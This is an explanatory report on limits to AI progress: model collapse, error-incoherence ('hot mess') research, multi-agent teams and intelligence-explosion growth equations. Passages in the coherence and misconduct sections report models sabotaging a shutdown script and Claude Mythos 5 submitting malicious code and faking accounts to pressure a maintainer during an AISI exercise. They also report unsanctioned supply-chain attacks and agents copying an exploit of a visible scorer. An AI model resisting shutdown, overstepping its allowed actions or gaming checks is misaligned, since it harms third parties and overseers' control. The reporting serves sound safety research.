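Whether a model counts as collapsed also depends on what it is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have if trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the accumulating chain in the table has collapsed, even though its error hardly changes after the tenth generation.

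Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, and his colleagues give a separate verdict for each definition. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error under realistic conditions, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases. They also think scaling laws may change in ways nobody can yet predict.

More recent work hasn't settled how much human data is enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that image-style generators stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that a chain needs more human data than earlier theory implied, and that small fixed shares are not enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists earlier studies in which mixing in synthetic data was harmful, harmless or helpful. The results vary with the kind of model, the quality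 of the synthetic data and whether old data stay in the mix, so no single percentage is a safe limit.

### Junk that people wrote

In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, "synthetic" means any data that differ from what the model will face in use, so badly chosen human text could do the same damage. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk as short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The comparison group was long posts that nobody had reacted to. They further trained four small models on different mixtures of the two, then trained each model again to follow instructions.

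The table gives Llama 3 8B's results on school science questions and on tests of finding and combining information in long texts. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering the science questions.

| Share of junk | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
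| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training only on junk data seriously damaged the models, which often skipped steps in their reasoning and became more willing to follow harmful instructions. Later training on clean data and instructions reversed only part of the decline.

But 20% junk had almost no effect, and about a quarter of the total fall in the science score occurred with no junk in the mix. When Xing and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini sort posts by quality, the harm was even smaller. A model trained on a mixture with 80% low-quality posts scored 77.6 on the science questions, slightly more than one trained on high-quality posts alone.

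The first definition of junk also mixes popularity with length, and a model trained only on very short posts might well get worse at reading long texts. Xing and colleagues found that popularity and shortness did different kinds of damage, so length isn't the whole explanation. The experiment used at most 1.2 million tokens of posts, all at the end of training, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. It is good evidence that developers can damage a finished model with a bad final round of training, but much weaker evidence about the effects of junk scattered through a huge and varied dataset.

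### Filters, repeated text and checked answers

Developers have filtered web text for years because a smaller, cleaner dataset can produce a better model. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which carefully filtered web text worked better than hand-picked collections. In another, researchers got the best results by removing duplicates and then discarding about half of the remaining text.

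Filtering for quality may not remove machine text, which may be fluent and accurate. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detector for training data, notes that earlier experiments on collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Detectors that estimate the share of AI text across millions of pages still misjudge many individual pages, so a developer who relied on them would discard some human writing and keep some machine writing.

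Developers can also train on the same human text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues report a 2023 finding that repeating text, or adding computer code, can make up for having up to three-quarters less text. But the benefit of repetition runs out, and even many passes were equivalent to having at most 3 to 15 times as much text.

Checking machine-made data before training on it can make the data more accurate than the average output of the model that produced it. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 57 correct ones and 4 wrong ones get through, so the next model trains on data that is 93% correct. The improvement comes from the checker, which brings in information from outside the loop of models training on model output, as the rules of a game do in self-play.

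The four wrong answers that got through are the kind the checker can't catch, and later models will learn them. The checker may also favor familiar answers over unusual ones, and *Screening Collapse* cites a 2026 finding that biased selection can speed up collapse. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues wrote that nobody had rigorously studied how well selecting synthetic data prevents collapse, and two years later *Preventing Model Collapse* still describes such methods as under investigation. The case for checked data is therefore strong for mathematics and code but much less certain for history, advice or fiction.

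### Whether leading developers meet the conditions for decay

Models degrade steadily only under an unusual combination of conditions. Each model has to learn mainly from the one before it, the developer has to discard the earlier human text, and no outside source can be correcting the errors. This also has to repeat for enough generations that small losses add up. Small models are commonly trained once on the output of a stronger model, which does not involve this repetition.

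Leading companies do not appear to work this way. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text from before machine-made text became widespread, and keep improving their filters. Shumailov himself told Science News that collapse is unlikely to affect users of the big companies' models, because those companies check their data closely. He was more worried about people who build models on a smaller scale.

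Outsiders can't confirm this in detail, because the companies publish little about their training data. Orion's modest gains, which The Information blamed partly on machine-made data, may have been one sign of harm. But the best models improved faster between 2022 and 2026 than before, while AI text grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of web pages. That rules out severe decay so far, though models might have improved even more with cleaner data.

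A slower loss of variety would be harder to notice. Science News gives the example of a model that becomes very good at describing furry cats but loses the ability to describe hairless ones. Most benchmarks would miss such a change because they test common subjects and report an average. Models could also lose knowledge of minority dialects, obscure trades and unpopular but correct opinions, which already appear rarely in training text.

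Old archives protect against some of this, since a collection from 2021 will always contain rare examples such as hairless cats. But developers also need recent human writing to cover new events, research and slang, and that writing gets harder to identify each year. Shumailov and colleagues expect this to favour companies that collected their data early, and to make records of real people's interactions with AI systems more valuable.

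## Do stronger models fail more erratically?

Even with clean training data, a stronger model would not necessarily be easier to trust, because it could make fewer mistakes but more erratic ones. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it makes the same mistakes each time.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Many warnings about superintelligence describe a system that pursues one wrong goal with great skill. In the best-known example, a paperclip company's owner tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows governments to build more factories. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out in a blog post that such stories assume a very intelligent system would also be very coherent, with all its actions serving a consistent set of goals. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their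 own plans. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

To test this idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Among living things, organizations and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

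The survey measured opinions, and the people who ranked coherence often disagreed. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that a plan too complicated for an observer to follow can look incoherent. An incoherent system could still be powerful. If a system's raw ability grew tenfold while the share it applied consistently to its goals fell from 50% to 20%, it would be four times as effective.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

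Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same questions over and over and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent part.

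The calculation is easiest to follow for computer code that must pass an automatic test. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of a model's attempts that pass. Then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so the error-incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that the model would succeed if it retried after a randomly chosen failure.

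Suppose a developer replaces a weaker model with a stronger one, and they produce these errors on the same set of tests:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 80% |

In 100 attempts, the weaker model fails 40 times, and about 10 of those failures would succeed on a second try. The stronger model fails 10 times, and about 8 of those would. Error-incoherence more than triples because consistent errors fall from about 30 to 2, while erratic errors fall only from about 10 to 8. A rise in error-incoherence therefore means that erratic errors make up a larger share of all errors, even though their total number may be falling.

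### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems. Other questions covered AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question because its estimates of bias and variance stabilized at about that number.

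Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, which the team picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched back and forth between two answers to the same question about disconnection. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length, though the larger ones got more answers right.

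Question difficulty can't fully explain the pattern, even though models reason for longer about harder questions, because longer answers to the same question also had more scattered errors. When the team split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were substantially more scattered. Longer reasoning may still not cause the scatter, because a model may also reason for longer when it has become confused.

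The effect of deliberately raising the models' reasoning budgets supports that interpretation. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger budget may give a model more chance to notice a mistake and backtrack.

Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the same holds for the two models in the table, averaging four answers would cut the stronger model's total error from 0.10 to 0.04, but the weaker model's only from 0.40 to 0.325. Scattered errors are therefore easier to remove than consistent ones, as long as someone can collect several answers before acting. That is no longer possible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

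### Larger models

Model size had a less regular effect. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, so the experiment showed no sign of the wall that Coveney and Succi describe, where adding resources would increase errors. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. Consistent errors fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while scattered errors fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

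The results were similar on the science questions and for two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

The clearest rise came from an artificial task. The team trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, these networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts, which makes it a different kind of inconsistency from that in the language-model tests.

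The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's abstract emphasized the settings that fit the theory. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. The post mainly objects to the word "incoherence", because a model that hardly ever made a mistake would count as almost entirely incoherent if its few errors were scattered, and a broken program that gave everyone the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

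The worked example supports this complaint, and one of the paper's authors accepted part of it in a reply to the post. The author wrote that "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and say the effect of long tasks is their most robust finding.

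Hägele and colleagues also make a theoretical argument: almost none of the possible systems of this general kind pursue a fixed goal, so nobody should expect to get one that does without considerable effort. The critical post answers that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet developers routinely train models to do it. That answer is persuasive because AI companies are making the effort, since they want agents that stick to a long task until it is finished.

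These experiments only partly support the hot mess hypothesis. They give good evidence that the proportion of errors that are scattered rises as reasoning gets longer, and weak, mixed evidence that it rises as models get larger. If people give better models longer tasks, that proportion could keep rising even though each new model is more dependable on the old tasks.

### Earlier cases of worse performance

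Researchers had already found tasks on which bigger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected such tasks and awarded prizes to eleven of them. In one, a model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models were more likely to recite the version they had learned instead.

Wei and colleagues at Google then ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again in a U-shaped curve. A medium-sized model may have memorized the saying so well that it repeats it instead of reliably following the instruction, while a larger model can follow the instruction despite having memorized the saying. Inverse scaling does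 occur, but a decline over a few model sizes is poor evidence of how the next size will perform.

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, had become less reliable in another way. Newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer to questions that older models would often have avoided, and they still failed on some questions that people find easy. This makes errors harder to spot, but it doesn't mean that the newer models had less knowledge. Suppose an old model gets 30 questions in 100 right and 10 wrong, and avoids the other 60, while a new one gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and avoids 5. The new model gives two and a half times as many wrong answers, but about a quarter of each model's answers are wrong.

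In 2025, Gema and colleagues found a version of inverse scaling in which some models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. This happened on tasks designed to bring out the problem, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. But Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on science questions. They note that studies of this kind do not separate consistent errors from scattered ones, so a fall in accuracy alone is not evidence for the hot mess hypothesis. Extra reasoning seems to help when a question needs it, but to reduce accuracy when it gives a model more chances to be distracted.

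### Tests on newer models

Some of the variation in these studies may not come from errors. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a perfectly coherent model could give different answers because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the work. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

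Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions, each with one clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious good answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another AI model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. An even split between two positions counts as two positions, and a 19-to-1 split counts as about 1.2.

Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including a version of Claude Fable, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. This is evidence against models becoming generally incoherent, but Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim that it proves the models coherent. The questions were short and the models had no tools, so the test does not cover the long tasks on which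 Hägele and colleagues found the most scattered errors.

Training had a large effect on consistency, even with no change in model size. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked "Who are you?" After further training on a narrow set of insecure code examples, it gave five incompatible identities. All the narrowly trained models in the study started from GPT-4.1, and all were less consistent than the leading models. Mixing ordinary data into the training of two of them restored their consistency to normal, although Graham and colleagues tried this only a few times. A model may therefore become erratic because of how its developers trained it, whatever its scale.

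Graham and colleagues also went back to the raw data of Hägele and colleagues and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. A measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, helps to explain how that can happen. They define the consistency of an agent's results on a task as

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

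where p is again the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table applies three measures to a single pass-or-fail task.

| Success rate | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

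A model that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more consistent by the first two measures, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. The results differ because variance and outcome consistency describe all the attempts, whereas error-incoherence describes the makeup of the failures.

The table also suggests why strong models can still seem erratic. As a model gets better at a task, it goes from failing almost every time, to sometimes succeeding, to succeeding almost every time. Its results are least predictable in the middle stage, so they vary most on tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon. A stronger model also goes through this stage, but on longer tasks.

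Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. They measured whether agents behaved the same way on repeated runs, handled small changes such as a reworded request, and reported confidence that matched their results. Reliability improved only slightly over the period and lagged well behind accuracy. This fits the slow improvement in METR's 80% horizons better than it fits the idea that stronger models are getting less reliable.

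Rabanser and colleagues' overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps and using similar amounts of money and time on every run, so an agent that knew several good ways to do a job could lose points for using them all. They accept that varied methods may be welcome in creative work, but they think variation makes an agent harder to audit. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

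### Misconduct with a purpose

In July 2026, a strong model went wrong in a much more organized way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

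These steps all served one purpose, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agents' actions as "sustained". An erratic agent would more likely have lost track of what it was doing.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulations and found the same kinds of failure. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Because these reasoning errors recurred in the same form, they are closer to bias than to variance.

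Stronger models behave worse in some cases but not in all. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed its scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which may have affected their behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, it would be a warning sign of more dangerous misalignment. Attack rates alone can't show whether that is happening, because a model may attack more often without pursuing its goals more consistently in general.

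The incident also shows that error-incoherence is a limited guide to danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If we treat the runs as attempts at a single task and score each one as acceptable or not, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or 79%. By that measure the misconduct was mostly erratic, because most runs did not include it. But within a single run, the model could still pursue a harmful plan through many steps. A member of the hot mess team, replying to the critical post, called consistency within a run a separate question that the team had not studied.

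Hägele and colleagues would expect consistent errors to dominate if training rewards something other than what the developers want. A more capable model will get better at earning that reward, so its scattered errors will shrink while the gap between the reward and the developers' intention remains. Their experiments could not show how large that gap is in practice because the tasks had well-defined right answers.

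Inconsistency between runs offers little protection when a company runs a model many times. A model that attacked an outsider in one of every thousand runs would have an error-incoherence of 99.9% on that task. Over a million runs, it would still attack about a thousand times.

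## Do many AI agents together become smarter or noisier?

A company that can run a million copies of a model can also have them work together. This is a form of scaling, because 100 agents working for an hour use roughly 100 times as much inference compute as one. The argument that millions of copies could produce superintelligence depends on how much ability the extra agents add.

### What a group can gain and lose

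A group can save time by dividing up work. It can also benefit when its members try different approaches or make different mistakes.

How much time extra agents save depends on how many of a job's steps must be done in order. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a job as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. If a job has 100 one-hour steps and its longest chain of dependent steps has 20, the job takes at least 20 hours, however many agents work on it.

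Coordination also takes effort. Agents have to read one another's messages, and they sometimes do the same work twice. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) draws on more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: bad system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

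Shared mistakes limit the gain from diversity. Majority voting works well when the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose that 20% of the questions touch on a misconception that every copy of a model shares, and that each copy gets 87.5% of the other questions right. One copy will score 70% and three copies voting will score 77%, but even a million copies can't score more than 80%.

### Errors passed along a chain

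Agents often work in sequence, each building on the last one's output, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. The table shows the chance of finishing a job without a mistake if each step succeeds 99% of the time and any check repairs every error it catches.

| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Check catches half of errors | 95% | 61% | 8% |
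| Check catches 90% of errors | 99% | 90% | 61% |

With the better check, a 500-step job goes from almost certain to fail to more likely than not to succeed. For the job to succeed 90% of the time, the check would have to catch about 98% of errors. A second agent can do the checking, but a copy of the first will tend to miss the errors that come from their shared blind spots.

### Small teams on a fixed budget

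In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work. In decentralized teams, the agents debated one another. Hybrid teams had a lead agent, and their members could also communicate directly.

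The table gives the range of results across the four kinds of team, as a percentage change from the single agent's score.

| Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

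The average change was −0.3%, so teams were neither better nor worse overall. They did best in financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, while the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an object in three quick steps. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the materials and make the object, though only the last job was necessary.

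Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule held in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark. But the paper calls the underlying statistical pattern directional rather than confirmed, because it is based on only six benchmarks.

The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not of how many more tasks the teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as many as single agents, which failed 53%.

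Kim and colleagues gave every system the same total compute, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, so each agent in a larger team had less to work with. The study therefore tested how best to divide a small, fixed amount of compute rather than the effect of scaling it up, and its largest teams had nine agents. The results are good evidence against splitting up work that has to happen in order, but little evidence about 1,000 agents with 1,000 times the compute.

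### Agents that think alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models have similar ideas, which would limit a mixed team's ability to avoid shared blind spots. The paper found that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, the metaphors formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 newer models from three companies. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the responses also included 36 rarer comparisons, among them a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They object that the original study had no human answers for comparison and that its test for sameness was too easy to pass. Of the pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different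 ideas, 20 to 32% still counted as the same. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, though they don't rule one out.

A river in four answers out of five is still a lot of repetition for a team of agents, even with models from three companies. But the rarer answers show that the models can produce other ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made responses more varied. Mixing models is not enough by itself to make a team perform better. When Kim and colleagues mixed models for web research, centralized teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralized teams gained 2 points.

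Communication can also destroy a team's existing diversity. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026), teams of 32 coding agents worked on a hard optimization problem. In some teams, every agent could see all the others' programs and scores, and in others, each could see those of only three or six. Agents that saw everything copied the leading program, even though its lead was small, and the team soon stopped improving on a hidden test. Once one agent found a way to exploit the visible scoring program, nearly all the others copied it. Over 90% of the resulting gains disappeared on the hidden test.

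A bad strategy spread this way in all four fully connected runs but in only one of 13 runs with limited contact. After the fully connected teams stalled, the others gained 5 to 16 times more on the hidden test. Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the same agents can improve or stall depending on who sees whose work.

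### Naam's case against swarms

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. He finds that at 100 agents, the gains measured in experiments are far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. When he extrapolates both to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude.

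A simple calculation shows why returns could diminish so fast. Suppose agents work independently, the quality of their attempts follows a bell curve, and someone can pick out the best one. The table shows how far above average that best attempt is expected to be, in standard deviations (a measure of the curve's width).

| Number of attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
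| Best attempt | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Going from one attempt to ten gains 1.5 standard deviations. Going from ten to a billion gains only about 4.6 more.

But this calculation leaves out that agents that communicate can build on one another's discoveries. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share files while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could. In another experiment, four agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best human version took 2,461 bytes, and the best by an agent working alone took 3,160.

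A constant fourfold advantage would not undermine most of Naam's argument, because in the bell-curve example the best of 400 attempts is only about half a standard deviation better than the best of 100. An advantage that kept growing would seriously weaken his argument, but Park and colleagues tested ARC-AGI-3 teams of at most 33 agents, which solved about 8% of the tasks. They also found that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or progress is hard to measure.

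Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that a million agents will be a million times as useful as one. It is a much weaker guide to how a billion agents would perform, because he extrapolates from small teams far beyond the data.

### Large teams in 2026

The largest teams of agents have had their clearest successes on work that a computer can check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of agents had translated a known proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after researchers moved them to a platform with a shared map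 of which theorems depended on which.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher directing them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

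That was about nine times as fast, with at least ten times as many agents. But the agents also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project, so the comparison can't show how much the extra agents contributed. The second project does show that 1,000 agents can stay organized for more than a day, at least when each piece of work is exactly defined and can be reliably checked.

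Other feats also lacked a comparison with one agent given the same compute. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost $20,000 and could build the core of the Linux operating system. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) puts a recent OpenAI swarm at about 10,000 agents, and many people credit a large swarm with the company's Navier–Stokes proof.

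Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, in which 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, reports that the team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the core folders that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those folders, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so cooperation helped mainly because the agents looked in different places.

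The agents also began to specialize and develop their own tools. Genewein and colleagues think the gains could compound, because specialization frees resources to run more agents, and a larger group can specialize further. If each round cut the cost of a job by 20%, the same budget would support about nine times as many agents after ten rounds. If the savings started at 20% but halved with every round, the number of agents would never grow by more than about 54%. Anthropic expects specialization and coordination to outperform uncoordinated searching eventually, but costs within the core folders were equal, which suggests that this had not happened yet.

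### Two million agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened to the public in January 2026. It attracted over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Some observers called it a possible "liftoff" moment.

Researchers' measurements were less dramatic. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of interactions grew with the size of the network much as it does among people, but that Moltbook was at or beyond the extremes of human networks on other measures. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of the upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents may have been imitating the surface of social media without sustained exchange.

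It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook also gave its members no common problem to solve, so it provides little evidence about whether large groups are more capable than single agents, and screenshots of agents discussing their human owners provide even less.

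### Where more agents pay

Adding agents helps most when a job splits into parts that need little shared context and each result is easy to check. Examples include searching code for flaws, proving a long list of mathematical statements and collecting information from many sources. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that most economically important tasks will split up well enough, though it calls the actual share an open problem.

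Using many agents helps least when each step depends on the last, or when one agent needs all the information. 冷眸 reports that when Anthropic scattered the important facts among several agents, groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts could. Conflicting goals also make groups perform worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks such as sharing a budget and placing a group food order. In all four settings, results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

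Thousands of AI agents can test small changes to a training method at once, but an experiment that depends on the result of a month-long training run can't start until that run finishes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore argues that the speed of any intelligence explosion would depend partly on how quickly better technology increases how much research can usefully be done in parallel.

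## Can AI-run research outpace diminishing returns?

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and each improvement makes them better or cheaper researchers. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. An intelligence explosion requires research capacity to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two.

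### The growth equation

Toby Ord works through the mathematics in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With any higher β, that percentage falls as A rises.

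For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of compute. If AI systems do all the research, the labour available is L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. This multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of the problems divides it by 2^β. Growth is explosive only if λ exceeds β, because the percentage growth rate then rises with every doubling. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls.

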